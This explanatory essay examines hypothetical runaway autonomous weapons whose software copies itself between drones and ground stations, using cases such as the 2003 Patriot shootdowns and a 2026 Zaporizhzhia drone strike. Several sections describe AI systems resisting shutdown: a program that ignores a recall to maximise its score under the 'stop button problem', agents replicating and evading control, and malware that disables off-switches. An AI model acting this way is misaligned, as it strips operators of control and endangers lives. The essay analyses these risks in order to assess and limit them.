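# Runaway self-replicating weapons: how an autonomous program could keep killing and spread across devices

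## What the scenario claims and what it needs

A runaway self-replicating weapon is a hypothetical system that keeps killing after the people who launched it can no longer stop it, and whose program copies itself to other machines. Nobody has publicly reported one, but it would combine two technologies that already exist. Armies deploy autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets, and computer worms, which spread from machine to machine without a user's help, have disrupted networks since the 1980s. It is still unclear whether the two could be combined, and whether the combination could spread through the world's armed machines faster than people could remove it.

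Suppose an army launches two hundred armed drones against enemy tanks in a strip of farmland. Each drone carries one explosive charge and can fly for forty minutes. Their targeting rule is too loose and also matches tractors and buses. The commander sees the first wrong strike and orders a recall, but enemy jamming blocks the order. The harm is still limited to two hundred strikes within forty minutes. Now suppose the drones' program can copy itself to other computers, first to the ground stations that charge and update the fleet, and from there to other fleets that use the same kind of station. The limit then depends on how many armed machines the program can reach before someone removes it. If some of those machines could build new drones, even that limit would no longer hold.

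### Weapons, programs and two kinds of copying

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's definition, given in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is similar and includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile" that somebody wrote beforehand. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. In the farmland example, the fault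 was in the target profile. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Mines fit the description, and so do some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until a target appears and then dive into it.

Governments have moved towards a shared description of autonomous weapons. In its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a group of experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons described systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, and added that a system still counts if a human set the parameters of the target. The group adopted a final report with an agreed characterization on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's statement to a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the convention's members gave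 themselves two years to develop an instrument but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Outside that forum the term still has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pointed out in 2026. One reason is that some weapons can run a whole mission alone, but the armies that own them keep a person in the decision through doctrine and policy. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, seems to be an example. It could count as autonomous by some measures, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. This matters for the runaway scenario because, if only a setting or a procedure keeps a weapon from attacking on its own, a software change might be enough to remove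 that limit.

A runaway weapon is an autonomous weapon that keeps attacking against its operator's intention, or after the operator can no longer stop it. The operator is the person or organisation that launched the weapon or program and could, in principle, stop it. The ICRC notes that almost all autonomous weapons in use today have a human supervisor who can step in while they work. A runaway therefore begins with the loss of this normal safeguard. Mines are an old exception. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), an essay on swarms of small killer drones, Alexey Turchin observes that mines go on harming civilians for decades after a war, but cannot move or look for new victims. Mines have persistence, meaning they keep operating without the operator. A machine that moves and fights can persist only until it runs out of energy or ammunition or wears out, and a program only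 until its copies are removed from their hosts, the machines they run on.

Self-replication can mean two different processes. In program replication, a program is copied to another machine, where the copy runs and can copy itself again. In physical replication, machines build new machines. Popular accounts treat the two as one, and fiction has done so for decades. For example, Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* and Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" depict killing machines that multiply and change with no people left to direct them.

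The spread of a program and the manufacture of new weapons need separate treatment. A program that copies itself gains control of machines that already exist, but it makes no drones, batteries or explosives. If the drones' program spread to ten thousand office computers, the fleet could still make only two hundred strikes. Copying a program also takes seconds and costs almost nothing, whereas a new drone requires metal, chips, motors, power and factory time. Defenders can stop a program by cleaning, repairing or disconnecting the machines it runs on, but to stop a factory they have to cut off its supplies or destroy it. Evidence about one also doesn't apply to the other, since a worm's success on a million computers doesn't show whether a robot can make a motor.

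Official rules also divide the subject. The American directive on autonomous weapons, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, excludes autonomous systems for operations in cyberspace. It would therefore cover the armed drone in the example but not a self-copying program built as a cyber weapon.

### Where a wrong goal comes from

The loose target rule is a fault that nobody intended. When the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted its list of reasons why an autonomous weapon might fail, including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding mistakes. The list also includes enemy cyber attacks, in which someone intends the harm. A malicious setting is one that an attacker slips into a weapon, or that a government or terrorist group writes into it from the start. In the third case,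 the program pursues a course that neither its makers nor an intruder chose. For instance, software trained to keep a fleet in action might come to treat the recall order as an obstacle. The evaluation organisation METR uses the term "rogue replication" for AI agents that acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown without human control.

Turchin and David Denkenberger sort dangers in much this way in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Their table lists a wrong command to a robotic army under human error and swarms of killer drones under human terror. An AI that kills people for its own ends appears only further down, among systems more capable than most humans.

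The origin of the goal determines what else the program starts with. A mistake in a target rule does not give a program the ability to copy itself. In the purely accidental version, somebody must have built the copying for another purpose, such as sending updates through a fleet, and the mistake must occur in that same program. A malicious author can supply the goal, the copying and a disabled off-switch together. A program acting on its own would have to work out the copying and the evasion, so this version requires the most capable program and the least human help.

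Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a scenario that combines malice and accident. A state builds a virus to wreck an enemy's infrastructure, and the virus later strikes the whole world, perhaps by accident. They cite Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, as proof that states write such programs. This is probably the most plausible of the accidental versions, because the state deliberately builds a dangerous program that can spread, and the only mistake is how far it spreads.

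### The argument for a "narrow AI virus"

The same 2018 paper contains the fullest early statement of the wider argument. Turchin and Denkenberger write that, to take over hardware around the world, a virus would have to adapt itself to several types of machine, find security flaws, and write messages good enough to trick people into installing it. Their "virus" is broader than a worm because it spreads partly by deceiving users. They argue that narrow AI, software that does one kind of task well but lacks a person's general ability, could be better than any human at some of these tasks without being able to improve itself or understand much else. In 2018 they had to rely on early text generators to argue that software could write convincing e-mails, a claim nobody would dispute today.

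Turchin goes further in his essay on drones, writing that if a robot army is ready, the program that turns it on human beings could be a few lines long: find a person, kill, repeat. The army's builders would already have done the difficult work of making machines that can fly, recognise targets and aim. He is right that a system need not be superintelligent to have, or be given, such a destructive goal. But the program would still have to reach the machines, take control from whoever commands them, and keep them supplied with energy and ammunition.

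According to Turchin and Denkenberger, the harm such a virus could do depends on how many machines it affects and how powerful they are. A virus in the control systems of nuclear weapons would not need many hosts. They thought human extinction was possible if a virus affected billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots. The danger becomes global if the vulnerable hardware is spread across the world or can act across it. They conceded that few computer systems in 2018 could hurt anyone directly, but they expected automation and the spread of internet-connected devices to change that, so that later attacks would be worse.

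The number of armed machines, at least, has risen a good deal since. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, which also reports that the United States announced a separate command for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026. The casualty figure includes drones flown remotely by pilots, so it is better evidence of how many armed machines there are than of how many are autonomous. Fielded autonomous weapons are fewer and harder to confirm. Just Security cites Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator, though the claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

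Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that a virus confined to any one of the domains they consider, which include military robots, civilian infrastructure, biotechnology and ransomware, would not cause extinction. Retellings of the scenario should include this caveat. They think a global catastrophe would require either many viruses at once or one that could affect almost all computers, and they have in mind a program deliberately written to do as much damage as possible. They add that if such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. The farmland fleet falls well short of this standard because its goal came from a mistake and its program has reached only drones.

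Neither paper establishes how likely any of this is. The joint paper classifies scenarios and leaves their relative probabilities to future work. Turchin puts the chance of extinction by drone swarms at 1 per cent, assuming that general AI arrives late, states build up huge stocks of drones, and someone accidentally issues an order to attack everyone, but he shows no calculation for this figure. He concluded that the drones existing at the time posed no global risk. At 30 dollars each, one drone for every person on Earth would have cost about 300 billion dollars, even with perfect delivery and no defences, and each could fly only a kilometre or two.

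### The chain of conditions

Turchin turned each objection to his own thesis into a condition. "Drones are expensive" became a requirement that they cost less than ten dollars, and "their range is short" became a requirement that they fly more than a thousand kilometres. The same method gives seven conditions for a weapon whose program copies itself.

| Condition | In the drone example | For a local disaster | For a global disaster |
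|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The target rule fits buses | Needed | Needed |
| No effective stop | The recall does not arrive | Needed, for minutes or hours | Needed, against many defenders and for much longer |
| Endurance | Batteries and charges last | One flight is enough | Needed, unless the harm is very fast |
| Copying | The program moves to ground stations | Not needed | Needed, unless the first weapons are already vast in number or power |
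| Access to machines that can kill | The stations lead to other armed fleets | Met at launch | Needed, across many owners and types of machine |
| Spread faster than removal | Each infected station infects more than one other before its owner cleans it | Not needed | Needed wherever copying is |
| Replacement of spent machines | New drones take the place of those that exploded | Not needed | Needed only if existing machines run out first |

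A local disaster requires only a wrong goal, a weapon already in the air, and a stop mechanism that fails for long enough. Its size depends on how much harm the failing system can do before a human can correct it, which Paul Scharre, an American writer on military autonomy, calls damage potential. A misdirected fleet could destroy a convoy of refugees without any program copying itself.

The remaining conditions turn a bounded accident into an unbounded one, and the outcome depends on which one is missing. If the program copies itself but never reaches an armed machine, the result is an outbreak of malicious software rather than a runaway weapon, though still costly and perhaps deadly where hospitals or power grids fail. If it reaches armed machines but defenders clean them faster than it spreads, the outbreak dies out. If every condition holds except replacement of lost machines, the killing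 lasts until the existing stock runs out. Drones that explode on their first target may fly only one sortie each, while a robot that can recharge and reload would last longer if something kept supplying it. Mass copying and replacement would matter little if the weapons were powerful enough, as in the nuclear case, where a handful of machines would be enough.

The seven conditions may be more likely to hold together than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests, because some of them can share a cause. If each had an even chance, a figure used only for illustration, and none affected the others, all seven would hold in one case out of 128. The conditions are closest to independent when the program's goal results from a simple fault, since a loose target rule makes neither copying nor access to other fleets more likely. A malicious programmer, however, would try to meet several conditions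 at once, since someone who writes a program to spread will also try to disable the off-switch and target devices that carry weapons. A program capable of pursuing its own goals would have the same reasons to secure these conditions together. Neither the programmer nor the program could alone determine how quickly defenders clean their machines, or whether a factory can make drones without people to run it.

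## How an autonomous weapon goes wrong and why it may not be stopped

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) is the most detailed analysis of the first two conditions, a wrong goal and the lack of an effective stop. Scharre, who worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon before joining a think tank, sets law and ethics aside. He assumes that the weapon usually works and asks how much damage it can do when it fails.

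### How a fault becomes damage

According to Scharre, an operator controls an autonomous machine by predicting what it will do, so as to use it only where it works well, and by correcting it when the prediction is wrong. A failure is any behaviour the operator did not intend, whatever the cause. The risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how much damage it does. An autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human gunner but do far more harm when it fails.

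The damage a faulty weapon does depends partly on a person's role in its cycle of finding and striking targets. With a human "in the loop", the weapon stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it continues by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can watch or intervene until the mission ends. The first wrong strike can happen under any of these arrangements, because operators often learn of a fault only from its effects, but the arrangement affects how many more strikes follow.

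A supervisor also needs time to understand what is going wrong. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control room had some 2,000 alarms. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A fast weapon could use up its ammunition in less time, even with a supervisor watching.

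A weapon's damage potential is the harm it can do before a person corrects it. This depends on its inherent hazard (how powerful the warhead is, and whether the weapon targets people or, say, only radars), the time from failure to correction, the speed of its attacks, its ammunition and its range.

Scharre compares how much damage the same fault could do in several weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position its crew already knows or suspects. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can explode only once. If the sensor began to mistake civilian equipment for enemy radars, a HARM would have little time to find a wrong target. A Harpy would have hours, and its crew might be unable to call it back. A reusable drone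 with several missiles, hypothetical when Scharre wrote, could make one wrong strike after another on a flight of eight to 24 hours, unless a person had to approve each one.

### The same fault in every weapon

Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters crossing the International Date Line on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computers shut down, and the pilots nearly lost the aircraft. The cause was a condition that the software's testers had overlooked, not an attack, and it affected all eight aircraft on the same flight.

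Testing reduces the number of such flaws but cannot remove them all. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after the most rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, traces many of the problems to how armed forces buy and develop software. After the warship USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy at first blamed the crew. Later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

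For this reason, Scharre thinks commanders should consider how much damage all the weapons of one type operating at the same time could do together. A fault that looks tolerable in one drone may be catastrophic if every drone in a fleet has it.

### An upper limit on the harm

A simple formula shows how these factors fit together. It is an illustration, not Scharre's own, and it counts wrong attacks:

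harm ≤ n × min(r × t, M)

Here n is the number of weapons with the fault, r is the number of attacks each makes per minute, t is the number of minutes before someone intervenes, and M is the number of attacks each weapon can make with the ammunition it carries. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets, because a weapon stops attacking when someone intervenes or when its ammunition runs out, whichever comes first.

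If a weapon attacks once a minute and carries enough ammunition for 40 attacks, an operator who stops it after five minutes limits the harm to five attacks. If the operator has lost contact, the weapon can make all 40. If 200 of these weapons have the same fault and nobody can reach any of them, they can make 8,000. The drones in the farmland example carry one charge each, so M is 1 and they can make at most 200 attacks, however long the jamming lasts.

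Every term in the formula is finite because an army launches a fixed number of weapons with a fixed amount of ammunition and fuel. There is therefore a limit to the disaster a runaway weapon can cause, unless it replicates or people reload it. Closer supervision lowers t, and a smaller magazine lowers M. Program replication could raise n after the launch, and physical replication could keep adding both weapons and ammunition.

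A finite harm can still be enormous, and the formula counts even a nuclear explosion as one attack. It also leaves out how people respond. Scharre worries that a wrong strike during a crisis could start a war that neither government wanted. A weapon that no longer responds to commands can cause trouble even without firing, because nobody can safely go near it. Scharre compares such a weapon to a mad guard dog, and its effect on an area to that of a minefield.

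### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air defence system Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot can fire missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles either automatically or after a person approves. The two cases are useful because official investigators examined them in detail and people were supervising the system both times.

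The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first. Early on 23 March, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's automatic identification system did not answer the battery's signal, most likely because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification system. Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers knew little about what else was in the sky.

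The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. As in the farmland example, the target rule was too loose, but here a human operator accepted the result. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Researchers call such uncritical trust in a machine "automation bias".

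Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone made them ready. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, explains how this safeguard failed. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only for the crews to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. An army board later recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

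The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out how many chances for error Patriot had. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the system may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Scharre notes that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error could seem safe to the officials who approve it, but it would make about 100 mistakes in a million encounters.

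Each Patriot failure brought down only one aircraft. Scharre credits the operators, who quickly regained control and halted the system once they noticed a problem. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* adds that they had physical access to the system and could disable it. Scharre suspects that a fully autonomous Patriot would have repeated the Tornado error, because the same conditions would have come up again. He thinks the circumstances of the F-18 loss were too unusual to recur, though. Nobody can test these judgments, but in training exercises Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft.

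After the war, the U.S. Army changed Patriot's hardware, software and procedures, and the Defense Science Board called for operators to have more control over the system. How much a supervisor helps also depends on the organisation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis system and finds that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

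### Why a stop order may fail

The Patriot crews were close to their equipment, but a commander whose drones are fifty kilometres away has only a software "kill switch", a command that tells the program to stop. As Defense One points out, the switch works only if the communications link is up and the weapon still responds to commands.

Enemies try to jam radio links, and radio works badly under water. People decide beforehand what a weapon will do if it loses its link, and Scharre distinguishes three settings. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one keeps choosing new targets. The farmland drones must have been fail-deadly. If they had been fail-safe, the jamming that blocked the recall would also have ended their search for targets.

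An army that expects jamming might choose the fail-deadly setting so that its weapons keep fighting when they lose contact. ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions. Its paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomy is most useful in conditions such as lost communications, but that these are also the conditions in which AI is most fragile and a human fail-safe is hardest to keep. ARI has a position to defend, but its point about communications follows directly from the reason for building such weapons, which is that they can fight without contact with their operators.

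Even if the order arrives, the program may not carry it out, because software can crash or an intruder can change it. Defense One explains that an enemy has to reproduce the pilot's controls to take over a remotely piloted aircraft. With an autonomous weapon, the enemy only needs to alter the high-level orders, and the weapon carries out the rest by itself. Scharre adds that a single intrusion could both cause the wrong attacks and keep the operators from regaining control.

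An army could remove a weapon's radio link to keep hackers out, but Scharre thinks this would usually not be worth it. Malicious software could still enter when the weapon connects to other equipment during maintenance, and the operator would have no way to recall it.

Financial markets offer a partial model for stopping autonomous weapons without waiting for someone to notice the problem. In May 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall of almost 10 per cent in the Dow Jones share index within minutes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices drop too quickly. In war no regulator can halt both sides, so each army has to build such limits into its own weapons.

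### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

Some makers build weapons with no way to stop them after launch. On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. The operators had chosen the area, and the onboard software selected the target within it, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. One drone missed, struck an apartment building and killed three civilians. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

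The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officers and investigators, who have a stake in the story, but it includes physical wreckage. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that air defence commanders first suspected full autonomy because the drone had onboard computers and no antennas, and that further forensic work confirmed it. The drone malfunctioned at least in the sense that it missed its target. It is unclear whether it failed in recognising the target, in navigation or in the final dive.

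In a narrow sense, each of these drones was a runaway from launch, since nobody could stop it. But each could attack only once, so the formula gives a limit of about six attacks. One of those attacks killed three people. Because the drones had no radio link, no program could have spread between them by radio during the flight.

With most AI-guided drones in the war, an operator still picks the target, and software takes over for the last seconds so that the drone can hit even if jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with such guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use it. Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*.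 Ukraine's former defence minister said these tests had killed no civilians.

### Whether a weapon would resist being switched off

A weapon might also receive a stop order and not follow it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) calls this the "stop button problem" and argues that diplomats are wrong to assume operators can always intervene. In its example, commanders try to recall a unit because the situation has calmed down. The system's objective is to "defend at all costs", so it treats the recall as conflicting with that objective and continues.

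The idea comes from AI safety theory, and Colijn and Podar cite a 2015 paper on "corrigibility", which roughly means that a system accepts correction from people. Suppose a program earns one point for every hour it defends a base. Obeying a recall would earn it no more points, while ignoring the recall would earn it an expected ten more. A program that only maximises points will ignore the recall, even without any fear of death.

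This argument depends on the program pursuing a goal over time, comparing possible futures, and being able to work out that the recall would lower its score. The program must also be able to reject the recall. If a separate mechanism can cut the power or override everything else, the program would have to find a way to disable it.

The weapons in use in 2025 and 2026 whose workings are publicly known do not seem to be of this kind. International Business Times describes software that learns from thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person" and searches the camera picture for a match. That description includes no model of the commander, the recall order or the drone's own future. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no means of receiving a recall order, so they could not have refused one. Amir reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck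 it* (2026) that a self-targeting drone a Swedish team tested in January 2026 had a continuous link and a pilot on standby.

Colijn and Podar give no example of a real weapon that resisted shutdown. Demarest's *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) explains that a widely shared 2023 story about an American military drone turning on the humans in charge of it was a "thought experiment". The experimental evidence for self-preservation comes from software agents, not weapons.

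Armies keep most of their software secret, so outsiders cannot rule out exceptions. The problem would become more realistic if an army gave long missions to a program that plans ahead and manages its own communications. A simple design error could produce the same result much sooner. For example, a program that ignores any command it cannot verify would ignore a genuine recall garbled by jamming.

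### Whether autonomy reduces errors overall

Supporters of autonomy reply that people in war also make terrible mistakes. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In the main phase of fighting in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties. CNA concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot will not eliminate the danger to civilians. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, add that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, but warn that it is often brittle, working well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones.

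The reply is strong on the average number of errors but weaker on the worst case. Suppose that 1,000 human-controlled weapons each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a wrong strike on a given day. There will be about ten wrong strikes a day and almost never more than 25. Now suppose that 1,000 identical autonomous weapons make no mistakes except on one day in 200, when a shared fault sends all of them against wrong targets. They average five wrong strikes a day, half the human figure, but make 1,000 on the bad day. These numbers are invented, and the real rates are unknown.

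Estimates of such rare failures are also unreliable. Scharre recounts that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, NASA's engineers put the chance of a fatal failure at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. An army that relied on an estimate like the managers' could badly underestimate the risk of a catastrophic failure.

Scharre prefers to combine people and machines. His example is C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortars. Its software tracks incoming rounds, aims the gun and blocks fire near friendly aircraft, while a person confirms each target before the gun fires. The software is more precise than a person, and if the system malfunctions, the person can stop it after a single engagement. When attacks come too fast for a person to confirm each target, a supervisor can only watch and interrupt. At least 30 countries had defences with such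 a mode when Scharre wrote in 2016. Neither arrangement is possible for a drone that has lost contact with its operator.

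## How long armed machines can run without people, and the rules that limit it

A drone that nobody can recall still stops when its battery runs out. Most armed machines in use today run out of power within minutes or hours. A few unarmed machines have run for months by collecting energy as they go, and landmines last for decades because they need almost no energy. Governments have also tried to limit weapons with rules on how long they may stay active, where, and against how many targets. These limits would restrain a runaway weapon only if they still worked when its program was faulty or an intruder had changed it.

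### Energy

| Machine | Time it can run | What ends the run | Could it wait dormant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap small drone (2018) | About 10 minutes | Battery | Yes, if it lands |
| Good camera drone | Up to about 45 minutes | Battery | Yes, if it lands |
| Walking robot | About 90 minutes | Battery | Yes |
| Harpy loitering munition | More than 2.5 hours | Fuel, or its single explosion | Not after launch |
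| Solar aircraft | 64 days (2022) | Crash | No, it has to keep flying |
| Wind-driven sea drone | 196 days (2019) | Wear, or the end of the mission | It can drift |

The figures for the camera drone (DJI's Mavic 3) and the walking robot (Boston Dynamics' Spot) come from their makers and assume good conditions. The solar aircraft is Airbus's Zephyr, and the sea drone is a Saildrone that sailed around Antarctica. Neither carried weapons, and people supervised both from a distance. Their records show how long the energy supply and structure lasted, not that a machine could fight for months by itself.

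In a 2018 essay, Turchin put a cheap drone's flight time at ten minutes and based his range of one or two kilometres on that figure. The range seems low, since a drone flying at 30 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in ten minutes. Even with a five-kilometre range, something larger would have to carry the drone close to its victims.

Turchin expected small drones with combustion engines to fly hundreds of times further than battery-powered ones, and thought a range of 1,000 kilometres was possible. But these drones still could not persist the way a mine does, because a person or another machine would have to refill their tanks. A solar aircraft can collect its own energy every morning.

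To stay up this long, solar aircraft have to be large and fragile. The Zephyr has a wingspan of about 25 metres but weighs around 75 kilograms, because sunlight provides little power per square metre and the aircraft has to store enough energy to last the night. It can carry a camera or a radio relay, but a load of missiles would be far too heavy.

### Drones that recharge themselves

A small drone could also land, recharge from a solar panel and take off again. Turchin estimated that such drones would probably be limited to about ten kilometres a day. He gave no calculation, but a simple energy budget produces a similar figure:

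distance per day = speed × (energy collected per day ÷ power used in flight)

Suppose a drone weighs about 100 grams and uses 20 watts to fly. A solar panel 10 centimetres square produces roughly 2 watts in full sun, so five hours of sun give the drone 10 watt-hours, enough to fly for half an hour. At 20 kilometres an hour, it covers 10 kilometres. It spends the rest of the day on the ground, where people can find it. In a northern winter, or under trees, it might not fly at all for days.

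At this pace a drone would need more than a year to cross a continent. Turchin wrote that it would take several years, and that such electric drones could not cross oceans, so people on very remote islands might survive. He also thought that self-charging drones lost on a battlefield could roam for a long time. This seems the more realistic danger, since it requires only a few drones and no plan to reach the whole world.

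Power lines are a much richer source of energy than sunlight. In 2024, researchers at the University of Southern Denmark described a drone that finds an overhead line with its own sensors, grips the cable and charges its battery from the magnetic field around it. In outdoor tests on a live line, the drone flew, landed and charged several times over a few hours without human help. The tests were too short to show how the gripper, motors and battery would hold up over months, though the team described the possible endurance as essentially unlimited. The method also works only where a line is carrying enough current. A runaway drone that charged from the grid would depend on people keeping the grid running, and they could switch off the lines it was using.

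Companies also sell docking stations that recharge drones automatically, as the ground stations in the farmland example do. They are probably the easiest way to keep a fleet flying without a crew. But a station has a fixed location and needs a power supply, so its owner can unplug it if somebody realises what it is charging.

### Waiting instead of flying

A machine that stays still can last much longer than one that moves. In Ukraine, pilots on both sides have landed small drones beside roads to wait for passing vehicles. How long a drone can wait depends mostly on how much of its equipment stays on.

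Suppose a drone has a 60 watt-hour battery and keeps half the energy for the attack. If a camera and an image-recognition computer draw 5 watts, the other half lasts six hours. If only a simple sensor drawing 0.01 watts stays on, the same energy lasts 3,000 hours, or about four months. A drone could combine the two by having the sensor wake the camera when something moves. These numbers are illustrative and ignore cold, damp and batteries' slow loss of charge.

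In the runaway scenario, dormancy makes it harder to know when the danger is over. People can come out of their shelters after an hour if every drone in a fleet flies until its battery is flat, but nobody can be sure it is safe for months if some of the drones may be lying dormant in ditches.

### Ammunition, wear and weather

Recharging a battery does not replace ammunition. It lets drones that explode on their target attack later and in other places, but does not raise the maximum number of attacks. A drone with a gun or several bombs could attack more times. Turchin thought it easy to imagine one that could kill 10 to 100 unprotected people, but he estimated that it would weigh ten kilograms or more, which would make it more expensive and easier to hit. It would also need more energy for each minute in the air.

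Machines also wear out. Turchin argued that to pose a serious threat, drones would need to operate independently for days to years and withstand bad weather. He compared them with smartphones, which can run for years if someone keeps charging them. But drones also have motors, bearings and propellers, which break more easily than a phone's electronics. Dust and snow cover solar panels, ice forms on propellers, and cold reduces the energy a battery can deliver.

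Small differences in reliability have large effects over a long period. Suppose 10,000 drones can recharge themselves and each has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down on any given day. After a year, about six will still work. If the daily chance is 0.2 per cent, about 4,800 will. Both rates are invented, but they show why a successful test over a few hours is weak evidence that a fleet could last a year.

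Repair would change the result, but it is the least developed part of the scenario. Without repair, or robots that build replacements, a fleet of mobile weapons starts shrinking once its crew leaves. Turchin's list of possible drone types includes a self-sufficient swarm with its own repair and resupply drones, but his only current example is the Pentagon's work on swarms. That work is evidence that drones can coordinate, but not that one can replace another's motor.

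### Landmines

Landmines are the clearest real case of a weapon that outlives its operator. Some still kill or injure people after the army that laid them has ceased to exist. The *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly count by campaign groups, recorded at least 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024 by mines and other leftover explosives, such as unexploded shells. About 90 per cent of them were civilians.

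A simple anti-personnel mine lasts a long time because it has little that can fail. It consists of a stable explosive, a waterproof case, and a pressure fuse, with no battery to run down or motor to seize. Mines are therefore a poor guide to how long drones would last, since most of the parts that would make a drone more dangerous than a mine also make it fail sooner.

Weapons that can move and search would each threaten a much larger area. A mine that someone has to step on endangers less than a square metre of ground, while a drone that can see and fly one kilometre in any direction endangers about three square kilometres. Turchin writes that most civilian victims of current wars live within a few miles of the fighting, about as far as a stray shell travels, but that an autonomous drone that has lost its target could go much further or wait much longer before it strikes.

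Mine-clearance methods would also fail against armed drones, because drones can move. Deminers map a minefield, fence it off and clear it, and the ground they have cleared stays safe. A drone could return to that ground the next day. But drones are easier to detect than buried mines, which can stay hidden until someone steps on them. Drones make noise in flight and show up on cameras and radar, and those that charge in the sun have to sit in the open.

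### What the law requires of mines

The most exact legal limits on how long a weapon can stay active apply to mines. They are in Amended Protocol II, the stronger 1996 version of the mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments also discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted the protocol, although none of them has joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

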